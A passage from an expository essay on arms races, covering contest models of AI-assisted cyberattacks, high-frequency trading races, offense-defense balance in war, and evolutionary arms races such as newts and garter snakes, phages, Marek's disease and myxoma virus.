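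AI could also increase what attackers stand to gain. If a hospital relies on AI for scheduling, records and drug orders, an intruder could disable more of its operations and demand a larger ransom. The hospital's own use of AI would then raise the stakes, even if attackers' tools never improved.

The effect on *m* is harder to guess. When two people look for the same flaw, who finds it first depends a lot on luck. If two AI systems searched the same code in the same order, the slightly faster one would nearly always win, which is what a high *m* means. But AI searches also involve chance, and there is no obvious reason for *m* to rise in every kind of attack.

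Defenders may also end up competing with one another. If a gang picks the target with the best expected payoff, a hospital that strengthens its defenses partly diverts the gang to another hospital, which then has a reason to spend more too. Bono argues that defenders therefore overinvest in private protection, but the argument is informal and not derived from a model with many defenders. The formal model, which has one attacker and one defender, is more reassuring. When it has a single equilibrium, investment converges to it from any starting point, so the race doesn't escalate forever. But if attackers' AI wears down defenses quickly, both sides settle at a high level of investment and keep paying for it.

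The result that better tools don't change budgets also depends on the ratio form. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyzes a contest with many entrants, where a fixed fraction of them win, luck adds to effort, and costs rise with the square of effort. Each entrant's spending is proportional to *V*²/*A*, where *V* is the value of a prize and *A* measures how expensive effort is. If a new tool doubles the effort that any given outlay buys, *A* falls to a quarter of its previous value and everyone spends four times as much. Spending rises because the same outlay now buys more effort while the size of the luck term stays the same, so spending has more influence on the result. If the prize is large enough, the entrants together spend more than all the prizes are worth.

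Whether equal gains cancel out and whether they raise spending therefore both depend on whether luck multiplies effort or adds to it.

### A race won by millionths of a second

Financial markets are one of the few places where the cost of such a race can be measured. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a "Red Queen" equilibrium in which traders buy more and more computing power to keep their position relative to one another. Their combined computing power also makes everyone's existing trading signals lose their value sooner. A planner acting for all the traders would cut this spending to zero, except where it produced new information of value to society.

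Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured what high-frequency traders compete for. When the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, offers to trade related assets elsewhere briefly still show the old price. The traders who posted those offers race to cancel them, while other traders race to accept them. An exchange handles messages one at a time, so one trader's message is handled first even if everyone sees the news at the same moment and has the same equipment.

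Researchers had found these races hard to count because a trader who arrives too late gets an error message, which ordinary market data leave out. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the full message traffic of the London Stock Exchange for 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same stock at the same price, usually within about 200 millionths of a second of each other, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

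Each of the 100 largest stocks had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next participant by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up roughly a fifth of all trading, and together they were worth about £60 million a year in the UK. The study's extrapolation to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how strictly a race is defined. The global figure is rough because it assumes other countries' markets work like London's, and it leaves out currencies, bonds and other assets.

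This is an estimate of *V*, the prize, not of what the firms spend to win it on things such as microwave links, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges. Under the formula, six equal firms competing with *m* = 1 would together spend five-sixths of the prize. Since a lead of a few millionths of a second is enough to win, *m* is probably much higher than 1, and the firms might spend nearly all of it. But the study has no data on their spending to check this against.

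The race has continued even as traders have become faster. They measured their speed in thousandths of a second a decade before the study, and in millionths or even billionths by the time it appeared. Not everyone kept up. The top six firms won 82% of the races, while participants outside the top six had posted 58% of the outdated offers that racers took. The fastest firms were racing each other, and slower traders were paying much of the cost.

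Ordinary investors also pay for these races, even though they don't take part, because anyone who posts an offer risks losing one and builds that risk into their prices. Aquilina and colleagues put race profits at about 4 pence for every £1,000 traded, and estimated that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The same shift to electronic markets had made trading cheaper overall, so investors lost only part of what they gained from it.

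### When an even balance is the expensive one

Traders compete for a prize, but states may also fight to remove a rival for good. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model two equal states that divide their resources between consumption and arms, then decide whether to attack. The winner of a war takes everything the loser had and never needs to arm again.

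Let *b* be the balance, measured as the number of defending units needed to match one attacking unit. If *b* = 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's forces for an even chance, and if *b* = 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's. An attacker with forces *A* beats a defender with forces *D* with probability *bA* / (*bA* + *D*).

Bressler and colleagues find that states do best when defense has a strong advantage, second best when offense does, and worst in between, whereas most scholars have assumed that states do worse as attack gets easier. Three mechanisms produce this U-shaped pattern.

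In peacetime, deterrence becomes more expensive as attacking gets easier. Each state has to keep enough arms to make attacking it not worthwhile, and that amount grows with *b*. Eventually the states can't afford enough arms to deter each other, and they go to war.

In a war, however, both sides arm most heavily when attack and defense are evenly balanced. If winning is worth *V*, each side spends *bV* / (1 + *b*)². At *b* = 1 this is *V*/4, the same as in the simple contest. Extra soldiers are a poor investment when either attack or defense is overwhelmingly strong. In the case of attack, this is because striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army.

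Wars are also shorter when attack is easier. In the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which ends in a stalemate with probability 1 / (1 + *b*). After a stalemate, both sides spend resources on another operation.

| Balance (*b*) | Each side's arms spending in a war | Expected number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (strong defense) | 8% of *V* | 11 |
| 1/3 | 19% of *V* | 4 |
| 1 (even) | 25% of *V* | 2 |
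| 3 | 19% of *V* | 1.3 |
| 10 (strong offense) | 8% of *V* | 1.1 |

With a balance like the one in the top row, states can usually avoid war while giving up little, even though the row's eleven operations make it look bad.

Bressler and colleagues use Napoleon's campaigns to illustrate the effect on arms. Good roads and rich farmland in Austria and Prussia favored a fast attacker, and Napoleon struck at once, with about 210,000 men against Austria and 160,000 against Prussia. Conditions in Russia favored the defender, so Napoleon spent half of 1812 assembling 685,000 men, and that campaign brought the heaviest losses of all. The case fits the model, although Russia's size would have called for a larger army anyway.

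In the model, states measure their arms spending as a share of their resources, so if AI makes both armies ten times as effective, *b* stays the same and so does the spending. The cost of the race therefore depends on where *b* started. If defense already had a strong advantage, the states stay at peace and spend little on arms, but if the balance was even, they remain in the most expensive part of the range.

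An *unequal* gain can also raise spending if it helps the side that was behind. Suppose attackers start at *b* = 1/3 and AI raises it to 1, making the two sides equal. In a war, each side's spending rises from 19% to 25% of the prize. If AI then raises *b* to 3, spending falls back to 19%.

Bressler and colleagues point out an important exception. When war is so destructive that even certain victory isn't worth it, nobody attacks, whatever the balance between offense and defense. They suggest nuclear weapons may have put much of the world in this position, so AI weapons that favor offense wouldn't necessarily lead to war. But their model leaves out accidental war and the harm war does to other countries, so it can't show whether more destructive weapons would be good overall.

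The benefits of strong offense also depend on the winner eliminating the loser, which doesn't happen in most hacking. A gang that breaks into a hospital doesn't take it over and stop spending on attacks, and a hospital that keeps a gang out this year will face it again next year. At *b* = 10, the gang and the hospital would each spend only 8% of the prize because security would do so little good, and the gang would get in ten times out of eleven.

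## Do species that evolve against each other stay level?

Formulas show what follows from assumptions about a contest, but not which assumptions are true. Species that eat, infect or poison one another have competed for millions of years, and biologists have measured how some of those contests turned out. Some rivals keep pace. In other pairs, one side has pulled far ahead, both have stopped escalating, or both keep changing without either getting stronger.

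### Van Valen's law

In the 1973 paper that brought the Red Queen into biology, Van Valen examined how long groups of related organisms last in the fossil record. He found that a group's age made no difference to its risk of extinction, even though older groups had had more time to adapt. Van Valen restated this "law of constant extinction" in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979). Within the error of the data, it held for all or almost all groups of ecologically similar organisms, though some kinds of organism faced a higher risk than others.

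Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. If *a* is the rate of extinction per million years, the share of groups that survive *x* million years is *e*⁻ᵃˣ. With *a* = 0.1, half of them are gone after about seven million years, and half of the rest after another seven. A group that has lasted 50 million years will last another ten million on average, the same as a new one.

Van Valen's explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, was that each species' improvement leaves its competitors and enemies worse off until they improve too, so none becomes safer. This resembles the claim that equal gains cancel out, applied to the survival of whole species.

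Later fossil studies have often contradicted the law. *A 450 million years long latitudinal gradient in age-dependent extinction* (2020) reports that extinction risk fell with age in more than 90% of cases across 21 groups of marine invertebrates. Younger species of sharks and rays were also more likely to die out, according to Nautilus' *What Does Evolutionary Age Have to Do with a Species' Extinction?* (2025). Insects fit the law better. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that age had no effect on extinction in stable periods, but older lineages fared worse during the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* reports a similar difference between the dinosaurs' stable period and their last ten million years.

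Even where older groups are less likely to die out, they may not have improved with age. Suppose 100 fragile groups each have a 50% chance of dying out every million years, and 100 sturdy ones have a 10% chance. In the first million years, 60 of the 200 die out, or 30%. After five million years, about 3 fragile groups and 59 sturdy ones remain, and only 12% of them die out in the next million. The average risk has fallen by more than half, although no group's own risk has changed. Van Valen knew that combining groups with different risks could produce such a decline. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, built a model on this effect alone, with one adjustable number, and found that it could account for the pattern in marine fossils.

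Chance could also produce the pattern without an arms race. The University of Kansas' *Scientists may have cracked the 'aging process' in species* describes a model in which similar species compete and chance determines which ones grow. A new species starts with a small population, so it either dies out early or becomes numerous enough to be less vulnerable.

The fossil curves are therefore weak evidence about whether rivals keep pace. Similar data on cyberattacks would be easy to misread. If old companies are less likely than new ones to be ruined by a breach, they may have learned to defend themselves, or badly defended companies may already have gone out of business.

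Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, rejected both Van Valen's law and his explanation for it. They pointed out that fossil species often stay the same for tens of thousands to millions of years, so adaptation isn't continuous. New enemies also don't usually drive their victims extinct, except on islands and in lakes. Elsewhere, the victims tend to survive in refuges that the enemy can't reach or where it does poorly.

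They also built a game with three species, each of which has a single trait and pushes the traits of the other two up or down. That makes six pushes and 64 possible combinations. All three species kept changing in one direction in only three combinations. In 53, every species either swung back and forth or settled down, because the pushes on it offset each other. The game treats all combinations as equally common and all pushes as equally strong, so these counts don't measure how rare lasting races are in nature. But the game shows how a third party could stop a race. A hospital under attack would like to lock down every machine, but its nurses need to log in within seconds, and the two pressures may hold security at a middling level.

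Vermeij and Roopnarine's last objection is that one species' gain need not be another's loss. The supply of resources has grown over the history of life, so competing species could improve together. For example, phosphate, a nutrient that limits growth in the sea, became nearly seven times as concentrated. In human contests, this objection applies to the stakes but not to relative power, since one side's chance of winning can rise only if the other's falls.

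### Fluctuation, escalation and chase

Biologists now mostly use the term "Red Queen" to describe how two species evolve in response to each other. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three modes of this process.

In the *fluctuating* mode, an attacker succeeds when its type matches the victim's. Suppose a lake holds two types of snail, each with its own parasite. While type A is common, its parasite has plenty of hosts and spreads. That reduces the number of A snails, so type B becomes common, and then B's parasite spreads. After many cycles, an A snail is no tougher than its ancestors. How well it does depends on how rare its type is at the moment.

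In the *escalatory* mode, the outcome depends on how far one side's trait exceeds the other's, as in the difference-form formula, so natural selection pushes both traits in the same direction. For example, some weevils use their long snouts to drill into camellia fruit. Camellias with thicker fruit walls keep more of them out, and thicker walls then favor weevils with longer snouts.

The *chase* mode also involves matching, but with many traits and no fixed set of types. Crossbills eat the seeds of lodgepole pines, and the shape of their bills has to suit the local cones. A pine gains by producing cones that the local bills don't fit, and the birds gain when their bills change to fit them. The shapes can keep changing without the cones becoming stronger overall.

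| Mode | What decides an encounter | What happens over time | Do both sides get stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating | whether the two types match | the same types take turns being common | no |
| Escalatory | whose trait is larger, and by how much | both traits grow | yes, while it lasts |
| Chase | how closely many traits match | the victim takes new forms and the attacker follows | not necessarily |

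Of the three modes, only the escalatory one fits the warning that AI raises the stakes. Escalation can end in several ways. The two species may reach an equilibrium in which more armor or a longer snout would do more harm than good. One species may drive the other extinct. Or the traits may become such a burden that both species lose some of them, after which escalation can begin again. Brockhurst and colleagues note that biologists have documented this de-escalation less well than escalation, though wild parsnips and the webworms that eat them show signs of it.

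A pair of species can also be in more than one mode at once. Wild flax and the rust fungus that infects it appear to have escalated when biologists compare distant populations, but they fluctuate within a single population over a few years. Cyberattacks are probably a mixture too. When a scammer rewords an email to get past a filter and the filter's maker blocks the new wording, they are in something like a chase, and the hundredth version of the email may be no more dangerous than the first. But attackers and defenders have escalated when both search code for flaws ten times faster.

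### Life against dinner

When a fox chases a rabbit, the rabbit risks its life but the fox risks only a meal. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, called this difference the *life-dinner principle* and used it to explain why one side might win an evolutionary arms race.

A fox with a gene that makes it slightly slower will miss an occasional rabbit, but it can catch another that evening and may still raise as many cubs. A rabbit with a gene that makes it slightly slower is more likely to be caught, and then it loses all the young it would have had. Selection should therefore remove genes for slowness faster from rabbits than from foxes, so the rabbits should evolve faster.

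According to Brockhurst and colleagues, lasting mutual adaptation arises more readily in models when selection is about equally strong on both sides. Most hosts and parasites meet that condition, but many predators and prey don't, which weakens the case for treating equal gains as the default in nature.

*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, by McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, describes a "rare-enemy principle" that works against the life-dinner principle. If foxes are rare, most rabbits never meet one, so being slow seldom matters to a rabbit, whereas every fox has to catch rabbits.

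Both principles have rough counterparts in hacking. A gang that fails to break into a hospital loses some time, while a hospital that fails to keep it out may lose its records and have to turn patients away. The hospital therefore has more reason to invest. In the earlier example, the hospital had $4 million at stake and the gang had $1 million, and the hospital spent four times as much. But a small clinic that has never seen an attack has little incentive to spend on defense, just as a rabbit in a field without foxes is under little pressure to get faster.

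The comparison fails at the next step. Rabbits get faster because the slow ones die and the fast ones breed. A hospital usually survives a breach, often with much of the same equipment, and better-defended hospitals don't reproduce. Having more to lose gives a defender a motive to improve, but improving also takes money, skill and time.

### Poisonous newts and resistant snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, on the west coast of North America, carry tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison strong enough to kill most animals that try to eat them, but common garter snakes do eat them. In some places the snakes have evolved altered sodium channels in their muscles, the pores that the poison would otherwise block. This resistance also makes them crawl more slowly.

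Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the two species at 28 localities from British Columbia to southern California. They measured the poison in the skin of 383 newts. They then used earlier tests, in which researchers had timed 2,449 snakes crawling before and after a dose of the poison, to estimate how much an average adult female snake in each place could swallow before losing half her speed.

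Snakes tended to be more resistant where newts were more poisonous, with a rank correlation of 0.71. This shows that the two traits rise and fall together from place to place, but not that the species are evenly matched. The correlation could be perfect even if every snake had ten times the resistance it needed.

Hanifin and colleagues therefore also asked what would happen if a local snake ate a local newt. If the snake kept more than 85% of its normal speed, they treated it as unaffected. If it kept less than 15%, the poison would paralyze or kill it and the newt could escape. At 18 localities, at least some meals fell between these limits, so a little more poison or resistance could still change the outcome. At the other ten, the snakes could eat any newt in the sample with no noticeable effect. They found no locality where the newts were too poisonous for the snakes to eat.

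At six of these ten localities, the newts had almost no poison and the snakes had only the slight resistance of their ancestors, so the arms race had probably never started. At the other four, all in California, the newts were moderately to highly poisonous and the snakes were the most resistant known. Hanifin and colleagues concluded that these snakes had been in an arms race and escaped it.

A single genetic change may have been enough for such an escape, since replacing one amino acid in the sodium channel produced the extreme resistance in one of the four populations. Once every snake can eat every newt, being slightly more poisonous no longer helps a newt survive, so selection stops favoring it and the race ends.

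The life-dinner principle would predict the opposite for rabbits and foxes. One possible reason for the difference is that the snake also risks its life, since eating a newt that is too poisonous can kill it. Hanifin and colleagues also acknowledged that the result might be unique to these two species.

Brockhurst and colleagues read the mismatches as a hint that some populations are de-escalating. Hanifin and colleagues found no support for this, because de-escalating populations should include mismatched ones with intermediate levels of poison and resistance, and they found none. They couldn't rule out that some of the six low-level populations had escalated long ago and since returned to low levels.

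Hague, Stokes and colleagues studied nine sites in Washington and Oregon more closely in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution* (2020). By the same test, snakes and newts overlapped at all nine, though the average snake was again more resistant than the local newts' poison required. To test whether each species had adapted to the other, they compared the newts' poison and the snakes' resistance with genetic markers that show how closely related the populations are and that natural selection probably doesn't affect.

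The snakes had clearly adapted to the newts. Local poison levels accounted for about half of the variation in snake resistance, and the snakes' ancestry added almost nothing. The newts' ancestry alone accounted for about 82% of the variation in their poison, and snake resistance added nothing. Neighboring newts seem to have similar amounts of poison largely because they interbreed. The study covered only nine sites along one coast, so ancestry is hard to separate from climate, which also changes from north to south. Hague and colleagues still think an arms race produced the extreme poison in central Oregon.

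The two studies are compatible because all four apparent escapes were in California, where Hague and colleagues took no samples. Their result mainly changes the interpretation of the 0.71 correlation. Two species can look evenly matched because each has driven the other's evolution, or because one has adapted to differences in the other that arose mostly for other reasons.

AI may produce the same ambiguity. Hackers get better models largely because AI companies are competing for ordinary customers, and would get them even if hospitals stopped improving their security. The two sides' capabilities could therefore rise together even if hospitals were doing most of the adapting.

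Both studies compare many places at one time, so the history of the race is an inference. A newt with slightly more poison gains nothing when the snakes are far ahead, so evolution can't easily close the gap in small steps. People can skip those steps, because a gang that finds its tools useless can buy or invent something different. One side in cybersecurity might still pull far ahead as the snakes did, for example through a change that closes a whole class of flaws, but its lead would be easier to overturn.

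### When resistance costs too much

Bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, reproduce fast enough for biologists to watch an evolutionary race from the beginning and rerun it. Biologists can also run *time-shift experiments*, exposing bacteria from one point in the race to phages from an earlier or later point. If the two sides are escalating, later phages should infect early bacteria easily, and later bacteria should resist early phages. If they are fluctuating, later generations have no such general advantage.

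In an experiment described by Brockhurst and colleagues, Hall and colleagues let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage called phi-2 evolve together. For a long time this looked like an arms race, with bacteria resisting more phages and phages infecting more bacteria. Then the escalation stopped. New types of bacteria and phage kept replacing old ones, but they could beat different opponents rather than more of them.

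The apparent cause was that each defense reduced the bacteria's capacity to grow. As these losses mounted, the bacteria became less able to evolve further resistance. Other experiments with the same two species support this explanation. The species escalated in a nutrient-rich liquid but fluctuated from the start in soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance reduces growth more.

These experiments are better evidence of cause than the newt studies, because researchers can control the surroundings and exclude other sources of selection. They show that escalation can stop before either side wins and while both are still evolving. We can't use them to predict where human rivals would stop, because people can raise more money, share a defense with an ally, or agree on limits.

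But they do suggest asking how AI changes the limits on escalation. If tools that are ten times better let both sides make ten times the effort on the same budget, as in the ratio-form contest, then AI is like adding nutrients to the soil, and escalation could go further before it becomes too expensive. AI won't necessarily ease other limits. A hospital still has to take a machine offline to patch it, and staff still lose time to every extra login. These disruptions could stop the defender from escalating while the attacker continues.

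Fluctuation can also look like escalation over short periods, because a cycle includes stretches in which a trait only rises, according to *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* (Buckingham and Ashby, 2022), a review that draws on 219 theoretical papers. A few years of improving attacks and defenses would therefore not show whether they were escalating or fluctuating. Security researchers could run their own time-shift experiment by testing old AI attackers against current defenses and current attackers against old defenses. If the current attackers were better only against the newest defenses, they would have adapted to those defenses without becoming more capable in general.

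### When luck ends the cycle

Fluctuation may not last either. Many models in which two types of host and parasite take turns being common forever assume that populations are infinite or stay the same size. Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues dropped both assumptions in *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen* (2013). In their model, each parasite kills a host of the matching type and produces another parasite, so the two populations repeatedly grow and shrink. Births and deaths also involve chance.

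A population crash can end the cycle because a small population can easily lose its rarer type, and then the two types can no longer alternate. Suppose one host in ten belongs to the rarer type and ten hosts survive a crash at random. The chance that none of them belongs to that type is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 100 survivors, it would be about 0.003%.

Gokhale and colleagues ran 50 simulations of populations that averaged 1,000. With booms and busts, one type usually took over quickly. This rarely happened when the researchers reset the populations to their original size after every generation. The time until a type disappeared grew exponentially with population size when that size was fixed, but hardly changed with booms and busts, because even a large population can become very small in a crash.

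Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020) compared five models in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?*, running each one 1,000 times for every combination of settings. They also found that cycles generally ended sooner when population sizes could change. Competition among members of the same species made the cycles last longer, especially in larger populations. Mutation could restart a cycle by bringing back a lost type. But Buckingham and Ashby note that random disturbances can also sustain cycles that would otherwise die away.

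All of this concerns the fluctuating mode, so it gives no reason to think chance would stop an escalating race. Gokhale and colleagues concluded that hosts and parasites probably evolve through repeated takeovers by new types, which is how biologists usually picture an arms race.

Human contests have busts too. A hospital that cuts its budget may lose the only engineer who understands an old system, and a police raid may scatter a gang with a rare skill. A type of snail that dies out returns only through mutation or migration, but people write things down, so an attack that nobody has used for ten years may still be stored on a disk and may work again if defenders have stopped guarding against it.

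## Do evolutionary races make infections and poisons deadlier?

A disease can become more dangerous while the share of infected animals it kills stays the same, if the animals' protection improves just as fast. To detect this, researchers need to compare old and new strains in animals without the improved protection, such as unvaccinated chickens or laboratory rabbits whose ancestors were never exposed to the virus. If the new strains kill these animals faster, the disease has become more dangerous. Biologists have made this comparison for two animal diseases.

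### Marek's disease in chickens

In 1907, the Hungarian vet József Marek described a disease that damaged the nerves of older chickens but killed few of them. Today the virus that causes it gives chickens tumors and kills more than 90% of unvaccinated birds, according to *Ancient chicken remains reveal the origins of virulence in Marek's disease virus* (Fiddaman, Dimopoulos and colleagues, 2023). The poultry industry spends over $1 billion a year on controlling it. Farmers have had vaccines since 1970, and losses in vaccinated American flocks are low. But more virulent strains have overcome one vaccine after another, so the industry has had to keep introducing better ones.

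These vaccines are a *leaky defense*, which prevents harm to its user but lets the threat persist and spread to others. A vaccinated chicken can still catch the virus, and it then sheds it in feather dust for the rest of its life. The dust stays infectious for months.

*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested whether an imperfect vaccine removes a natural limit on how deadly the virus can be. A strain that kills a chicken within days has little time to spread to another, but it has much longer if a vaccine keeps the chicken alive.

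Researchers infected 20 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated chicks with each of five strains. The mildest strain killed 60% of the unvaccinated chicks over two months, and the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days. Only a few vaccinated chicks died, all late in the experiment and from the most virulent strains.

On any given day, vaccinated chicks shed less virus than unvaccinated chicks infected with the same strain. But unvaccinated chicks infected with the deadliest strains died before they shed much virus, while vaccinated ones kept shedding for weeks. Over the whole infection, vaccination reduced the total virus shed for the mildest strain but raised it by several orders of magnitude for the deadliest.

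Read and colleagues then put ten infected birds in with ten healthy, unvaccinated birds to see whether the virus spread. When the infected birds were unvaccinated, no healthy bird caught either of the two deadliest strains, but when the infected birds were vaccinated, every healthy bird caught the virus and died.

A third strain took six days longer than the deadliest two to kill all the unvaccinated birds. Those extra days were enough for the birds to shed about a hundred times as much virus, and all their sentinels became infected and died. Even so, this strain spread sooner from vaccinated birds.

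On a modern farm, neighboring chickens are usually vaccinated too, so Read and colleagues repeated the test with commercial birds. The deadliest strain infected every sentinel, vaccinated or not. The vaccine protected the sentinels from death, so they shed virus for about two weeks longer. The strain can therefore keep circulating in a fully vaccinated flock where few birds die.

### How leaky is too leaky?

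Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, explain the effect with a standard formula from epidemiology. The number of new infections that each infected animal causes, in a population with no immunity, is

*R*₀ = *β* / (*ν* + *α*).

Here *β* is the number of animals that one infected animal infects per day, *ν* is the rate at which infected animals recover, and *α* is the rate at which the disease kills them. The average infection lasts 1 / (*ν* + *α*) days, so the formula multiplies the daily rate of spread by the length of the infection. A strain dies out if the result is below 1.

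Suppose that a chicken stays infectious for 40 days unless the disease kills it sooner. A mild strain infects one new bird every ten days and kills none. A deadly strain grows faster inside the bird, so it infects one new bird every five days, but it kills its host after four. With invented figures for three vaccines, each given to every bird and each preventing all deaths, the results are:

| Vaccine | New infections per bird, mild strain | New infections per bird, deadly strain |
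|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0.8 |
| halves the daily rate of spread | 2 | 4 |
| cuts the daily rate of spread by 90% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| blocks all spread | 0 | 0 |

The deadly strain dies out without a vaccine, but with the leakiest vaccine it spreads twice as well as the mild strain and will probably replace it. Any unvaccinated bird would then catch a disease that kills in four days instead of one that doesn't kill.

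A vaccine that blocks all spread can't have this effect, because no strain passes between birds. The third row shows that an imperfect defense can also protect others, as long as it stops enough of the spread that even the deadliest strain causes fewer than one new infection per infected bird.

Computer security has leaky defenses too. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware without paying. But if it doesn't find out how the intruders got in, or doesn't tell anyone, they can use the same method on the next hospital. The comparison is only partial, because a gang keeps its tools when a victim shuts down.

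### Did the vaccine make the virus deadlier?

Read and colleagues showed that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation, but they noted that their data don't show that vaccination caused those strains to evolve. Poultry farming changed in other ways over the same decades. For example, chickens raised for meat now live half as long as they used to, so a virus that kills them early loses less time to spread.

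The history of the virus also suggests that its rise in virulence had more than one cause. Fiddaman and colleagues recovered its DNA from chicken remains at archaeological sites and found that it had been infecting European birds for at least 1,000 years. They tested an old version of the gene that now drives tumors and concluded that the ancient virus probably couldn't cause tumors. The first recorded increases in virulence date from the 1920s, about half a century before the first vaccine. The researchers think that the growth of the world's chicken population gave the virus more chances to mutate, and that leaky vaccines then sped up its evolution.

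Trimpert, Groenke and colleagues (2017), in *A phylogenomic analysis of Marek's disease virus reveals independent paths to virulence*, compared the genomes of 20 strains and estimated that one highly virulent lineage arose in North America and another in Eurasia, both around 1966. They noted that this is close to the start of mass vaccination. But their likely range for the North American lineage, 1962 to 1969, ends just before the vaccines came into use, so vaccination may have spread this lineage without creating it.

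A leaky vaccine can also help unvaccinated neighbors. In a larger experiment, Bailey, Cheng and colleagues put infected chickens, some of them vaccinated, in with more than a thousand unvaccinated ones for two days at a time (*Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence*, 2020). Nearly all the exposed birds caught the virus. Among those infected by unvaccinated birds, 98% became visibly diseased, compared with 53% of those infected by vaccinated birds. The first group also died at about six times the rate of the second, probably because vaccinated birds shed less virus and so gave their neighbors a smaller dose.

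This can be reconciled with the sentinel experiment, in which Bailey and colleagues used a less virulent strain and introduced the neighbors 13 or 20 days after infecting the first birds. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two deadliest strains would have been dead by then. A leaky vaccine reduces the dose that neighbors receive and lengthens the infection. If a strain is mild enough to spread without the vaccine, the smaller dose matters more and the neighbors benefit, but if it would otherwise have died out with its host, the longer infection matters more and the neighbors may die.

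### Growing faster or slipping past

Bull and Antia doubt that many other diseases would evolve as Marek's did, partly because the argument works only if killing the host limits a pathogen's spread. If a disease kills one host in a thousand, a strain that killed ten in a thousand would lose less than 1% of its chances to spread, and a 1% gain in its daily rate of spread would make up for that. Such diseases haven't become much deadlier, so something else is probably preventing it. With influenza, for example, people who feel very ill may stay home and meet fewer others.

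Bull and Antia also distinguish two ways for a pathogen to overcome a defense that slows its growth. It can grow faster, which makes it more dangerous to anyone without the defense. Or it can change so that the defense no longer recognizes or affects it, which leaves unprotected hosts no worse off. Evidence from drug resistance strongly favors the second route. Bacteria usually resist an antibiotic by keeping it out, breaking it down or altering the process it attacks, and some resistant bacteria even grow more slowly.

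This is close to the difference between chase and escalation in the last section. Evading one company's scanner doesn't make malware more dangerous to people who never had that scanner, but a faster way to find flaws endangers everyone who runs flawed software.

Marek's disease may be unusual because of how farmers raise chickens. The birds live crowded together and die young, nearly all of them get the vaccine, and dust from a dead bird can still infect others. But Bull and Antia say they cannot fully explain why this virus became so deadly to the unvaccinated when other viruses, including those that human vaccines target, did not.

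The vaccines have still been worth using because they have greatly reduced the industry's losses. It is less certain that they can keep up as the virus evolves. Reports of vaccine failure have come from Ethiopia, Iran, Turkey, Thailand and China, according to *Epidemiology of Marek's Disease Virus Type 2*.

### Myxoma virus in rabbits

Marek's disease began mild and became deadly, but myxoma virus was at its deadliest when it first reached European rabbits. In its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, it causes only a harmless skin growth, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. Australia released the virus in 1950 to control the European rabbits that were ruining its farmland. The virus killed over 99% of the rabbits it infected, and within months tens of millions, possibly hundreds of millions, had died.

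The virus then became milder. Mosquitoes carry it from the skin of one rabbit to another, and the original strain killed a rabbit in 10 to 12 days. Strains that killed in 17 to 28 days took over because they gave mosquitoes more time to pick them up, according to *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022). These strains still killed 60% to 95% of laboratory rabbits.

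Meanwhile, wild rabbits were evolving resistance. In 1961, the original strain killed only 71% of rabbits from Ouyen, Victoria. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) compares such tests by placing viruses and rabbits on a single scale, measured in standard deviations. On this scale, the death rate depends only on the gap between the virus's virulence and the rabbits' resistance, as in the difference-form contest, and it is 50% when the two are equal.

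| Virus (virulence) | Rabbits (resistance) | Death rate |
|---|---|---|
| original strain (3.4) | never exposed (0) | over 99.9% |
| original strain (3.4) | Ouyen, 1961 (2.85) | 71% |
| Lausanne strain (5.2) | Ouyen, 1961 (2.85) | 99% |
| Lausanne strain (5.2) | Snowy Plains, 1984 (4.62) | 72% |

The 71% comes from a test, and the other rates follow from the scale. The Lausanne strain is the one a French landowner released in 1952. The death rate is almost the same in the second and fourth rows, even though both the virus and the rabbits are much stronger in the fourth. Either virus would almost certainly kill a rabbit with no resistance, so the death rate had little room to rise.

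Some recent strains of the virus kill faster. Kerr and colleagues infected laboratory rabbits with strains collected between 2012 and 2015. One killed all six susceptible rabbits in an average of 9.1 days, compared with 12.5 days for the Lausanne strain in the same trial. But the recent strains varied widely. Another killed five of six susceptible rabbits, in an average of 23 days, and none of the six that had some resistance.

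Strains from the 1990s that were highly lethal to laboratory rabbits killed about half or fewer of the wild rabbits of the time. Kerr and colleagues suggest that the virus evolved to suppress inflammation in the skin of resistant rabbits, so that mosquitoes could keep picking it up. In rabbits without resistance, the same ability can shut down so much of the immune system that bacteria invade the whole body.

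Because these rabbits die in a different way, Kerr and colleagues question whether the new strains' virulence should be compared directly with that of the old ones. Antibiotics extended the survival of rabbits infected with a 1993 strain from about 12 days to 16, but made no difference to those infected with the original strain. The groups were also small, and repeated tests of the same strain sometimes gave quite different results.

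### Was it an arms race?

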